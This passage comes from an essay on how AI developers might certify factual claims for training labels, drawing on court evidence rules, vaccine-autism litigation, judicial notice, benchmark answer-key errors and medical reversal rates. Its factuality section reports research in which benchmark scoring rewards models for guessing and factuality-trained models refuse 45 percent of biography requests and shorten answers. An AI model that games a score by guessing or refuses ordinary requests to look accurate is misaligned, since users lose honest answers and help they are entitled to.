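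Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main requirements. Under the version in force since 1 December 2023, the side that offers an expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury,
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data,
- it comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

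Capra (2024), who has worked since 1996 for the committee that drafts the rules, explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* why the committee amended the rule. Similar requirements had existed since 2000, but many judges admitted experts with thin data or badly applied methods and left the jury to decide how much those defects mattered. The amendment puts the burden of proof in the rule's text so that judges won't overlook it.

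An expert who passes this test has persuaded a judge that the opinion is probably a reliable piece of work. The opinion may still be false, and two experts who contradict each other can both pass. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a court's decision to admit an opinion as evidence that the opinion is true.

The committee also discussed a problem familiar to developers who write rules about hedging. Capra proposed forbidding experts to overstate their conclusions, after finding that forensic experts had done so in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. Other members asked whether an accident investigator who says that a driver "definitely" caused a crash has overstated anything, and they expected arguments over wording in nearly every trial. The Justice Department also opposed the ban, preferring its own guidelines for forensic experts, which forbid claims of a zero error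 rate but let an examiner announce a "source identification." Capra never understood how that differed from a "match," despite hearing it explained at four meetings. The committee instead made a small change to the last requirement and added an explanatory note. In the note, it tells forensic experts to avoid claiming complete certainty when their methods are subjective, and tells judges to get an estimate of the error rate where possible.

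### Hair and bite marks

For decades, examiners at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) compared hairs under a microscope and told juries that a hair from a crime scene matched the defendant's. In 2015 the FBI reported on 268 trials in which such testimony had helped the prosecution. In 257 of them, or 96 percent, its examiners had claimed more than the science supported. This figure measures how often examiners overstated the evidence, and some of those defendants were no doubt guilty. But Santae Tribble spent 28 years in prison after a Washington prosecutor told the jury there was perhaps one chance in ten million that a hair came from someone else. DNA tests later showed that none of the 13 hairs in the case was his and one came from a dog.

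Courts could have asked for an error rate for microscopic hair comparison much earlier. Juries had been hearing this kind of evidence for generations when, in 2002, FBI scientists published DNA tests of 80 hairs that examiners had matched under the microscope. Nine of the hairs, about 11 percent, came from somebody else.

Courts first admitted bite-mark evidence on an even weaker basis. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court accepted testimony from three dentists that a defendant's teeth matched a wound on the victim's nose, while conceding that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. Other courts then cited *Marx* as a reason to admit similar testimony. An Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder in 1992, largely because experts said his teeth matched the marks on the victim. DNA cleared him ten years later, after he had spent part of that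 time on death row. In 2023 the US standards agency, NIST, concluded that bite-mark analysis lacks a sufficient scientific foundation.

Capra writes that most courts have kept to precedent despite critical reports from the National Academy of Sciences and a presidential science council, although some states now let prisoners reopen convictions when the science changes. Because courts rely on precedent, a long list of rulings may rest on very little evidence. If one judge looks at the research and fifty others cite that judge, a developer should count them all as one certifier, as with fact-checkers who copy each other.

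### What a verdict establishes

In most civil cases, the side with the burden of proof has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. This fits the earlier formula for a threshold, *F* / (*F* + *H*), which gives 50 percent when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. They are roughly equally bad in a lawsuit over money, because one side loses whatever the other wrongly gains. Criminal juries need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally refuse to put a number on this standard, but the jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That ten-to-one ratio gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91 percent.

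The same events can therefore lead to different verdicts without either jury making a mistake. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, and a civil jury held him responsible for the deaths in 1997, though the second jury also heard some different evidence. Neither the criminal nor the civil standard is strict enough for a register of settled claims. A developer can learn even less from a lost case, because a claimant's failure to reach 50 percent doesn't show that the claim is false.

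The American litigation over vaccines and autism shows how much a court can add and where its authority stops. In 1986, Congress created a compensation program in which officials called special masters decide claims of vaccine injury. More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism or a similar disorder. Many blamed the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, a mercury-based preservative called thimerosal, or a combination of the two. The families' lawyers and the court agreed to try a few test cases first.

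*Cedillo v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (Hastings, 2009) decided a family's claim that a vaccine had injured their daughter. The record included 23 expert reports, 658 medical articles or excerpts, and three weeks of testimony from 17 witnesses. The family needed a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect in their daughter's case, and symptoms that began at a time consistent with the theory. They only had to show that their claim was more likely true than not, a standard Hastings calls "50 percent plus a feather," and the law resolves close calls in favor of the injured.

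The family fell far short of the required proof. Their theory required measles virus from the vaccine to persist in the child's body, and Hastings found that the laboratory that reported the virus had produced unreliable results. The family's main expert on autism considered any onset within three months of vaccination consistent with the theory, but admitted that he didn't know how long the virus would take to reach the brain. Hastings also concluded that the girl had shown signs of autism before the vaccination. He wrote that he would have reached the same result even if he had ignored the epidemiological studies.

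Two other special masters rejected similar claims on the same day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No evidence of autism-vaccine link, court rules*, a lawyer for one of the families said the three cases were considered among the strongest. A list kept by the U.S. Court of Federal Claims shows that judges reviewed all three decisions that summer. Disability Scoop's *No Autism-Vaccine Link, Court Finds* reports that a higher court then upheld *Cedillo* and that every test case failed, including those about thimerosal alone. The three special masters' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because their cases shared much of the expert evidence, though each analyzed it separately.

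A verdict of "not proved" wouldn't justify having a model say that vaccines don't cause autism. Hastings's written reasons give that statement more support, because he found a link "extremely unlikely" and said the case wasn't close. But he was summarizing studies from around the world that a developer can read directly. He also stressed that the special masters decide each petition on its own merits, so his ruling didn't formally dispose of the other 5,000.

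Awards from the same program are even harder to interpret. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) notes that the government settles many cases, paying without conceding that a vaccine did any harm. Claimants can also win without proving a cause. If their injury appears on an official table and began within the listed period, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. The health secretary can change the table by regulation, subject to challenge in court.

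That presumption could change without any new science. Axios' *HHS pressed to expand vaccine injury table* (2026) reports that Aaron Siri, a lawyer and ally of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has petitioned to add more than 300 conditions to the table. The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026), an opinion essay by a law professor, argues that Kennedy is preparing to bring autism cases into the program. The table already covers some brain injuries that start within a set interval after vaccination, such as 5 to 15 days after an MMR shot. If Kennedy widened that interval, families could win compensation for seizures that followed a vaccination by coincidence. In August, Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (2026) reported that Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence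 that vaccines cause autism. If a developer derived labels from compensation awards, a change in regulation might then reverse a model's answer.

### A different system in Italy

Italian civil courts have no juries, so they have less need for a gatekeeper like Rule 702. The judge typically appoints an expert, the parties may hire their own to comment, and the judge weighs everything and gives written reasons. This avoids a contest between experts whom each side picked for their confidence. Capra cites a survey in which 84 percent of American lawyers said that an expert's adamant support for their position mattered in deciding whom to hire.

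But the Italian arrangement depends heavily on which expert the court appoints. In 2012 a court in Rimini ruled that the MMR vaccine had caused a boy's autism, and ordered the health ministry to compensate the family. The court relied heavily on the 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield that had started the MMR scare, although *The Lancet* had retracted it in 2010. In 2015 an appeals court in Bologna overturned the ruling after a new expert found no causal link.

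For three years, an Italian judgment and a set of American ones contradicted each other on the same scientific question. The biology is the same in Rimini and Washington, but the courts had different evidence, and a judge generally can't have the parties do another study. A developer who treated verdicts as proof of scientific fact would have needed a reason to prefer one country's courts. The obvious reason is that the American record contained far better science, but a developer who could assess that could have relied on the science directly, without the verdicts.

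### Judicial notice

Federal Rule 201 allows a judge to take judicial notice of a fact, accepting it without evidence, if it is "not subject to reasonable dispute" because people in the area generally know it or anyone can readily confirm it from sources whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question. A judge can do this without a request, and must do it if one side asks and supplies the necessary information. The other side can insist on a hearing, even after the judge has taken notice. A civil jury must accept the noticed fact, but a criminal jury doesn't have to. The Ninth Circuit's *Judicial Notice* describes a judge who took notice that a bank had federal deposit insurance, then told the jurors that they remained the sole judges of the facts.

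The rule covers only *adjudicative facts*, which concern the parties and events in a case, and not *legislative facts*, the general assumptions that judges make when they interpret or develop the law. The drafters' notes to the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* illustrate the difference with *Hawkins v. United States* (1958). In that case, the Supreme Court kept a bar on one spouse testifying against the other because it thought such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. Nobody had proved this, and reasonable people could have disputed it. In 1980 the Court narrowed that bar, reasoning that a marriage in which one spouse is willing to testify has usually broken down already.

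The drafters defend letting judges use disputable facts by arguing that the law would otherwise stop developing. That is a good reason for courts, which have to decide the case in front of them. But as a result, a general statement in a judicial opinion, even one from the Supreme Court, may have met no standard of evidence. The opinion alone therefore lets a model state as fact only that the court made the statement.

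General scientific claims mostly fall outside Rule 201. An earlier model law had mentioned "propositions of generalized knowledge," but the drafters dropped the phrase because they doubted that judges instructed juries on general truths from encyclopedias, or that they should. A judge may rely on an understanding of radar when deciding whether to admit a speed reading, but that is different from explaining to jurors how accurate radar is. So the strictest procedure American federal courts have for recognizing facts rarely certifies the general claims that matter most to a developer.

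California's rules more broadly cover "facts and propositions." In 1980 the Institute for Historical Review, a group of Holocaust deniers, offered Mel Mermelstein $50,000 for proof that the Nazis had gassed Jews at Auschwitz. Mermelstein had survived the camp, where the Nazis murdered his mother and sisters. He sent in his testimony, and when the group failed to pay, he sued for breach of contract. His lawyer asked the court to take judicial notice of the gassings to avoid having to argue about them at trial. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Mel Mermelstein Who Survived Auschwitz, Then Sued Holocaust Deniers in Court* (2018), the legal team still assembled a file of supporting evidence more than three feet tall.

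On 9 October 1981 Judge Thomas Johnson agreed to take judicial notice that "Jews were gassed to death at the Auschwitz Concentration Camp in Poland" in the summer of 1944, according to the court papers that Overman transcribed. This is much narrower than judicial notice of the Holocaust, which is how people often describe the ruling. Johnson added, "It is simply a fact." The noticed statement gives a place, a time and a method, so it could go into a claim record with hardly any editing. The deniers later agreed to pay $90,000 and to apologize for the distress they had caused.

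The notice applied only to that lawsuit, so Mermelstein had to request it again in a later one in 1991. The defendants' lawyer argued that historians were still pondering the subject and compared it to the number of Jupiter's moons, which keeps changing as astronomers find more. Judge Stephen O'Neil asked, "how about a new fact?" The lawyer offered none, and O'Neil granted the request, relying on both Johnson's ruling and his own view that the gassings were beyond dispute.

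*Mermelstein* is probably the closest a court has come to doing what a developer does when it decides to treat a claim as settled fact. But Judge Johnson could rule in a few sentences because survivors, investigators and historians had already established what happened. A developer should take its evidence from the historical record and use the ruling as an example of good wording.

### What developers can borrow from courts

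Court procedure is more useful to a developer than court verdicts. A developer could place the burden of proof on whoever wants to settle a claim, so that the model hedges until that person has made the case. Without such a rule, a tired committee may settle a claim because nobody objected.

Written reasons also help. Readers of the 174-page *Cedillo* decision can learn not only that the family lost, but also that the evidence was one-sided, which parts of the theory failed, and that the outcome didn't depend on any single type of study. A claim record with a paragraph of such reasons would let a later reviewer see whether a new study affects anything the decision relied on.

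Assigning someone to argue the other side can expose weaknesses that a sympathetic reader would miss. The government's experts in *Cedillo* examined the virus laboratory's procedures and equipment in detail, which the family's doctors had little reason to do. A developer could ask a qualified critic to attack a claim before a model states it as fact. The critic's fee should be the same whatever the outcome, because advocates who profit from winning tend to overstate their case.

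*Daubert*'s question about error rates is the easiest to borrow, and forensic hair comparison shows the risk of not asking it. FBI scientists eventually used DNA to check their examiners' hair matches, and a developer can likewise test a certifier on claims already known to be true or false.

### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed moving some of these procedures out of the courtroom. In a 1967 article in *Science*, he complained that government advisers mixed scientific findings with their own political preferences, and called for a separate institution to judge the scientific questions in a controversy. In 1976, a White House advisory task force that he chaired published a plan for testing the idea, which became known as the *science court*.

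The procedure would begin with a policy dispute, such as whether to ban a food additive. Each side would have a case manager, an advocate with scientific expertise, who would list the factual statements that mattered to the decision. The opposing case manager would accept or challenge each one. If the two couldn't agree on a challenged statement, it would go to a hearing, with cross-examination, before a panel of scientists from neighboring fields who had no stake in the result. The panel would publish its conclusions about the facts and make no recommendation about policy.

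Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly, and the repeated tumor counts in Douglas's dioxin case support that doubt. Some scientists also feared that an adversarial hearing would reward debating skill, or that the public would treat the panel's conclusions as final long after the evidence had changed. Others asked who would pick the judges. The task force proposed an experiment to see how serious these problems were, which seems reasonable, but no federal agency ever ran it.

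Minnesota came closest to holding a science court. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich offered one to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line and worried about its effects on health. The farmers also wanted to contest whether anyone needed the line and why it should cross their land, questions that a panel limited to scientific facts couldn't have answered. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the utilities finished the line.

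The farmers' objection is weaker against a developer, who can have a model state what is known about electric fields without telling anyone where to build. The objection about finality is stronger, because a model repeats a verdict to millions of people who never see the hearing. For a developer, the most useful part of Kantrowitz's plan may be the exchange of lists before any hearing. Two opposed experts could go through fifty statements about a power line and perhaps agree on forty, including one about the strength of the field at a given distance. Those forty would be good candidates for a register, and the other ten would show exactly where the experts disagree.

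## Turning a certified claim into a training label

Once certifiers have approved a claim, the developer has to convert their verdict into a training label, which can take several forms.

### Choosing the form of the label

The simplest label is "true" or "false." It is easy to collect, but it doesn't distinguish a claim that is 97 percent likely to be true from one that is certain. Under the *Brier score*, a common way of grading probabilities, a model that gives a claim probability *q* gets a penalty of (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the label is "true" and 0 if it is "false." If the developer labels the 97 percent claim "true," a model that answers 97 percent gets a penalty of 0.0009, and a model that answers 100 percent gets none. Training therefore pushes the model toward answering 100 percent, even though the claim is only 97 percent likely to be true.

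If the developer could score the model against the facts instead of the label, the expected penalty would be

0.97(1 − *q*)² + 0.03*q*² = (*q* − 0.97)² + 0.0291,

which is lowest at *q* = 0.97. The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A developer can restore that incentive by using 0.97 as the label and penalizing (*q* − 0.97)².

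True/false labels distort a model's confidence only when the developer rounds up by labeling every very likely claim "true." Out of 100 claims that are each 97 percent likely, about three are false. Labeling all 100 "true" trains the model to answer 100 percent. If the three false claims are found and labeled "false" instead, a model that can't distinguish them from the others still does best by answering 97 percent.

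Probability labels are also hard to use, because few certifiers supply a number, and a number doesn't determine how the model should word its answer. Both "yes" and "almost certainly" could express 97 percent. Graded scales, such as GRADE's four levels of certainty, are easier for people to apply, but the developer must still decide how the model should answer at each grade.

A developer can also label the answer instead of the claim, with an instruction such as "state this flatly" or "say that the evidence is mixed, and explain why." OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, similarly grades answers against written criteria. Its 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 of these for 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI also drew up 34 consensus criteria, which it applied only where physicians agreed that they fit. Some of these concern whether the answer expresses uncertainty when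 it should.

Instructions suit settled claims best, because "settled" describes how the model answers. The developer should still store a probability beside each instruction. The model can then answer "yes" to a plain question and "about 97 percent" when asked how likely the claim is. The developer can also find the affected claims if it later raises its threshold for treating a claim as settled.

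### Combining certifiers that disagree

Certifiers sometimes reach opposite verdicts on the same claim. Under a majority rule, the developer follows the larger group. Under a veto rule, one dissent keeps the claim open. A weighted rule gives more influence to certifiers with a better record in the relevant field, and odds make this influence easy to calculate. A certifier that is right 98 percent of the time is right 49 times for every error, so its verdict multiplies the odds by 49. One that is right 80 percent of the time multiplies them by 4. This assumes that the certifiers' errors are independent.

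The vaccine rulings make a good test case. Between 2009 and 2012, three bodies considered whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. The American special masters rejected the claim in 2009, and a committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2011 that the evidence favored rejecting a causal link. The court in Rimini accepted a link in 2012.

A majority rule would have settled the question, two to one, in the vaccine's favor. A veto rule would have kept it open until the Bologna court overturned the Rimini ruling in 2015. For the weighted rule, suppose the National Academies are right 98 percent of the time and each court 80 percent, and start from even odds. The courts' opposing rulings cancel out, which leaves odds of 49 to 1, or a 98 percent probability, that the vaccine doesn't cause autism. That claim would pass a threshold of 95 percent but fail one of 99 percent.

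None of these calculations adjusts for the Rimini court's reliance on Wakefield's retracted paper, which led it to dissent. Because of that reliance, its ruling deserves no weight. Without the ruling, the odds would be 49 × 4, or 196 to 1, if the American decisions and the National Academies' report were independent. They weren't entirely independent, because they drew on some of the same studies.

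Under a better rule, the developer would first count certifiers that rely on the same evidence as one, then weight the rest by their record in the field. If a certifier from the relevant field dissented, the claim would stay open until somebody had answered the objection in writing. This keeps the main benefit of a veto, that one expert may have noticed something the others missed, but doesn't let a court relying on a retracted paper block a claim about medicine.

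The weights also need evidence. Even without an answer key, disagreement between judges limits how accurate they can be on average. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) reports that human judges in MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, agreed 80 percent of the time. If two judges give opposite answers to 20 percent of yes-or-no questions, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 90 percent.

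### A claim record for the MMR vaccine

The record below is an illustration and doesn't describe any developer's practice. It relies mainly on studies of large populations. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on 657,461 Danish children. Those who had received the MMR vaccine were 7 percent less likely to be diagnosed with autism, with a confidence interval from 15 percent less likely to 2 percent more likely. Cochrane, which reviews medical research, published a combined estimate in 2021 that pooled only this study and an older Danish one, so the review and the Danish research should count as one certifier. Anjali Jain and colleagues also found no link, using separate evidence from insurance records for 95,727 American children.

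No study can exclude a very small effect, and this is a better argument against a flat statement than Wakefield's paper, which described 12 children. About 1 percent of the Danish children had an autism diagnosis, so a 2 percent increase in that rate would mean roughly 2 extra cases per 10,000 children. But there is no good evidence that this effect exists, and a model that hedged for this reason would also have to hedge about harms that nobody has reason to suspect, such as baldness.

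| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. |
| Scope | The combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, given to children on a standard schedule. Other vaccines and other side effects, such as fever seizures, need their own records. |
| Certifiers | National Academies (2011); Danish studies and Cochrane, counted once; Jain and colleagues (2015). |
| Independence | The Danish and American studies use different children and different records. The National Academies also considered the older Danish study, so there is some overlap. |
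| Dissent | US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, since 2025, on the ground that studies haven't ruled out a link. |
| Strongest contrary evidence | Studies can't exclude an increase of about 2 cases per 10,000 children. Answer: nobody has good evidence of one. |
| Probability | Above 99 percent. This is a judgment, not a calculation. |
| Label | State flatly. |
| Permitted phrasing | "No, the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism." The model may add that large studies in several countries found no increase in risk. |
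| Phrasing to avoid | "Experts disagree about this." "Studies have ruled out any effect in any child." |
| Reported beliefs | If a user says that someone believes the vaccine causes autism, acknowledge the belief, and correct it where relevant. |
| Date | 5 December 2026 |
| Next review | December 2027, or sooner if a study of more than 100,000 children finds a clear increase in risk, or if a journal retracts a study listed here. |

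### How AI datasets fix the right answer

Developers don't publish their training labels, so the best evidence of how reliable they are comes from *benchmarks*, public sets of test questions with answer keys. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote the 817 questions of TruthfulQA (2021) to prompt models to repeat popular misconceptions, and they also wrote the reference answers. They counted as true 94 percent of the answers given by a person who could search the web. In the other 6 percent, either the person or the key could have been wrong.

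*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. One contractor wrote each question and answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if a second contractor independently gave the same answer. A third contractor then answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. On inspection, 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the third contractor's. The other 28 revealed real problems with the questions, such as two reputable websites giving different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

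Wei and colleagues therefore estimate an error rate of about 3 percent. Their check would miss any error that all three contractors copied from the same page, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

The main SimpleQA score also rewards guessing. If a model answers a share *c* of all questions correctly and attempts a share *a*, its score is 2*c*/(1 + *a*). An extra guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model that scores 40 percent should guess even when it is only 21 percent sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers, which Kalai and colleagues later proposed for tests in general. Hedging doesn't change whether an answer is graded right or wrong, so training on these grades could teach a model when to decline a question but not when to hedge.

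Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They found other faults in it, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions left. They then dropped 145, or 12 percent, because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. This doesn't refute the 3 percent estimate, because by then they had deliberately favored questions that leading models got wrong, and in some of those cases the model was presumably right and the answer key wrong.

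The researchers also replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, they accept anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. This raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 percent without any change to the model. Claim records need similar ranges, or a correct answer with different rounding will count as an error.

Later benchmarks vary in how much they check. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of questions whose answers must all have support in Wikipedia and whose facts must be permanent or tied to a date. Auditors of *MisleadQA* (2026) found a problem in only one of 150 sampled items, which shows that the items were well constructed. They did not establish that the answers are true, because they assumed that the source facts were correct. Other 2026 benchmarks test more than single short answers. *ListQA* (2026) requires lists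 of facts, and *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) measures whether a long answer is complete.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Answer keys are least reliable when the questions are too hard for most reviewers to check. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 expert questions in subjects from mathematics to classics. They accepted a question only if leading AI models answered it incorrectly, and they didn't expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. The research group FutureHouse found that published literature contradicted about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

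The organizers then reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam's journal article, reports expert disagreement of about 18 percent on these questions. The figure rises to 25 percent if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between the two groups comes from whether they require consensus. The organizers prefer consensus because in several cases one reviewer knew of something, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer and that others had missed. They estimate 15.4 percent disagreement for the whole exam.

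The entry requirement probably raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 succeeded. If 3 percent of the attempts had a wrong answer key, that would be 2,100 questions, and the models would have been marked wrong on nearly all of them. Wrong keys would then make up about 16 percent of the successful questions. A developer who picks training claims by looking for those its model gets wrong will collect bad labels in the same way.

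In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Many repairs affected only the explanation. But GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed and about 10 points on the whole text-only exam, which implies that roughly a quarter of the questions had such a change. Part of that gain may be circular, because the experts could consult AI models' answers and proposed repairs. For each uncertain question, the researchers recorded the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who could resolve it. A developer could do the same for claims it can't yet settle.

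Audits also need a random sample. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about documents, checked questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for. This finds errors efficiently but leaves the overall error rate unknown. By the same arithmetic as for Vickers's facts, finding no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen claim records would suggest an error rate below about 1 percent.

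### Does the training carry over to other claims?

A register can contain only a small share of what people ask about, so the training's effect on a model's other answers matters. The evidence suggests that a way of answering carries over much better than knowledge does. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model on code numbers for terms in a standard biological vocabulary. Of 379 terms left out of the training that the model had previously got wrong, it later got only 5.8 percent right. For most of the terms it got right, it could already produce the right number occasionally before the training.

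By contrast, *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that practice with certain forms of question helped models answer new questions of the same form, even when the practice used wrong answers about the capitals of other countries. If models can learn form separately from truth, training a model to state thousands of settled claims without hedging might also make it state open claims that way. Nobody has shown this for hedging, but a developer could test it with open claims kept out of the training.

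*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trained small models to write accurately about one subject and tested them on others. After training on plots of books and films, the share of supported claims in one model's biographies rose from 30 to 69 percent. But the biographies also shrank from 63 claims to 14, and the model refused to write 45 percent of them, up from 1 percent. Shorter answers account for much of the improvement in accuracy. Training the same model on biographies containing randomly chosen claims, without checking whether they were true, still raised its accuracy to 53 percent. The best method reached 77 percent.

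That method trained the model on its own statements, keeping only those that its internal activity suggested it believed. Training on text from Wikipedia reached only 55 percent. The researchers argue that this is because true but unfamiliar statements teach a model to assert things it doesn't know. A developer should therefore check whether a model already knows a claim before training it to state that claim flatly.

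A more recent comparison is discouraging. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) applied five published training methods to the same small model. None significantly improved on the untrained model, apart from one small gain on biographies and one misleading result from a model that gave one-word answers. Two reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 18 and 25 percentage points. The researchers used less training than the original studies and tried only one model, so larger efforts might do better.

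The rewards explain some of these failures. One method rewarded any claim that a search supported, whether or not it answered the question, and 36 percent of the resulting biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. The automatic checker that Amatya and colleagues used for long answers treats a true claim as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it. On claims where two human reviewers agreed, the checker was right about 97 percent of those it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. A developer who used such rejections as "false" labels would train the model to deny many true statements.

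### Keeping facts apart from beliefs

A label marks a claim as true or false, but users also ask about what people believe. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues introduced KaBLE, a set of tests that covers such questions, in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks, "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false. In the 2025 journal version, Suzgun's group reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o got 98.2 percent right when the belief was true and 64.4 percent when it was false.

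Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, repeated this task with ten open models and 18 ways of stating a belief. With "I believe," the models did 28 percentage points better on true claims than on false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt." In about 43 percent of the written reasoning sampled, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true, which wasn't the question. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the rest.

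Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 percent for "I believe" and three similar phrases, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37 percent. The models could evidently do the task but were judging whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. Training on thousands of true and false labels could strengthen that habit, so a developer should include examples in which a user states a false belief and the model has to acknowledge that the user holds it. The developer shouldn't simply tell the model to stop checking facts, because, as Nguyen and Salim warn, this could suppress corrections that users need. The reply to a parent who writes "I think the MMR vaccine caused my son's autism" should acknowledge the belief and also say that the vaccine doesn't cause autism.

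## Planning for settled claims that turn out wrong

Some claims in a register will turn out wrong, however careful the certifiers were. To decide how soon to recheck each claim, a developer needs a rough idea of how often this happens. The developer also needs a way to correct a model that has already learned a wrong claim.

Nobody has measured how often settled claims in general turn out to be wrong. The most useful figures come from medicine, where researchers regularly test what doctors already do.

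### How often medical practices fail a later test

In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. They counted a *medical reversal* whenever a study found an established practice no better than a lesser treatment. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive.

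In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) added *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and later years of the first journal. They counted only randomized trials and dropped 19 apparent reversals after checking them against systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a question. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers trials in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. The reversal rate in each case depends heavily on the denominator.

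| Study | Reversals | Share of all articles or trials on a practice | Share of tests of established practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 146 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 64 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |

Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals in the second row. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist. Counting only the confirmed cases would lower the rate from 24 to 13 percent.

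Advisory Board (2013), a health care research firm, said the first study showed that about 40 percent of current medical practices may be ineffective. But the 40 percent applies only to practices that somebody chose to test and one journal chose to publish, and researchers mostly test practices they doubt. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 are doubtful and 900 are solid, and that half of the doubtful ones and 1 percent of the solid ones don't work. If researchers test 80 doubtful practices and 20 solid ones, about 40 percent of the tested practices will fail, although only about 6 percent of all 1,000 don't work.

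A practice is also different from the factual claims behind it. National guidelines used to recommend thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots developed in 10 percent of those with stockings and 10.5 percent of those without, and the stockings caused more side effects. The trial overturned the claim that the stockings prevent clots in these patients, but it gave no reason to doubt the more basic facts behind the practice, such as that clots often form in the legs of people who can't move.

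Both points suggest that core facts are overturned much less often than these rates imply. The rates could still understate how often weak, untested claims are wrong, because a mistake can't be counted as a reversal until someone looks for it.

Guidelines offer a second measure, because their writers reconsider every recommendation for each new edition, including the ones nobody doubted. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) looked for 619 top-grade recommendations from 11 American cardiology guidelines in the next edition of each. They found that 80 percent remained, 9.2 percent had been downgraded or reversed, and 10.8 percent had been left out, though an omission may only mean that the advice had become too obvious to include. Of the recommendations supported by several randomized trials, 90.5 percent remained, compared with 73.7 percent of those based only on expert opinion. In the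 group supported by several trials, 3.8 percent had been downgraded or reversed and 5.7 percent left out, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

### Choosing a review date

A developer can turn such figures into a *hazard*, the rate at which surviving claims fall each year. If the hazard λ is constant, the share of claims still standing after *t* years is *S* = e^(−λ*t*), so

λ = −ln(*S*) / *t*.

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Kaveh Shojania and colleagues followed 100 reviews of medical treatments and looked for signs that each needed updating, such as a main result gaining or losing statistical significance, an effect changing in size by at least half, or a newly reported harm. Half of the reviews had such a sign within 5.5 years. Assuming a constant hazard, the rate is ln(2)/5.5, or about 0.126 per year, which means that roughly 12 percent of the surviving reviews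 go out of date each year.

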